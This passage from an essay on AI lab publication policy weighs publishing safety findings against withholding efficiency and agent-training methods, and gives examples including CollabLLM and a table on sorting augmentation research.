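Secrecy also concentrates power. Two companies and the officials they told now know where some widely used cryptography fails, while everyone else has to trust their account of the danger. Similarly, the British committee has to judge how fast AI is improving itself without seeing most of the evidence. People who hold such information can shape the decisions that depend on it, even if they have no bad intentions.

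### A selective rule

Many people who write about publication propose roughly the same compromise, in which labs publish their safety methods, the risks they find and how capable their models are, but hold back efficiency gains and recipes for training agents. Bostrom favoured openness about safety more than about code, and Christiano wanted to publish test results without training methods.

A lab can usefully adopt the rule of publishing safety findings and withholding methods on its own, because the findings help others even if rivals publish nothing. Outsiders can also check more than they could if the lab kept everything secret. Withholding methods works only until another lab finds or publishes them.

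Under this rule, a lab must publish information about risks and withhold efficiency gains, but these categories overlap. The worst overlap concerns one of the most serious risks, that AI will speed up AI research. The best evidence of that risk includes how quickly a lab's methods are improving and why, which is partly the same information the lab is supposed to withhold. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic is an example.

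Safety methods can also make models more capable, as training from human feedback did. A report on capability can point rivals towards a new approach, as OpenAI's charts for o1 did. Some efficiency gains mainly help people with little money. Under the rule, Thinking Machines Lab would have withheld its posts on LoRA and on-policy distillation, which would have hardly affected the leading labs but would have hurt small teams, including safety researchers.

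Augmentation research is especially hard to sort, because the rule has no category for it.

| Augmentation research | What the rule implies | Why that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A display that helps people review an AI's code | Unclear, since it is neither a safety method nor a training recipe | Publishing it would help people and add little autonomy |
| CollabLLM's training method | Withhold, if it counts as an agent training recipe | It taught models to ask people what they want, which an unattended agent rarely needs to do |
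| Records of experts correcting an AI's work | Unclear, since they are data and not a method | Developers could use them to train a model to work without the experts |
| A measurement of how much an assistant speeds up AI researchers | Publish, as a capability level | It warns the public, but also shows rivals where such an assistant would pay off |

A lab could sort its work better by asking who could do something new after reading it, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's approach. The review display would let supervisors catch more mistakes. The experts' corrections might let a developer with enough chips automate a job it could not automate before, even if the people who collected the corrections only wanted to build a better assistant.

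Once the leading labs all have a method, keeping it secret no longer slows progress at the frontier, although it may still delay smaller developers. A lab could therefore set a date for reconsidering each secret and show an evaluator its reasons for any extension. If it keeps a method secret after its main rivals have it, it should have to explain which remaining developers it is trying to delay and why delaying them justifies the loss to outside researchers.
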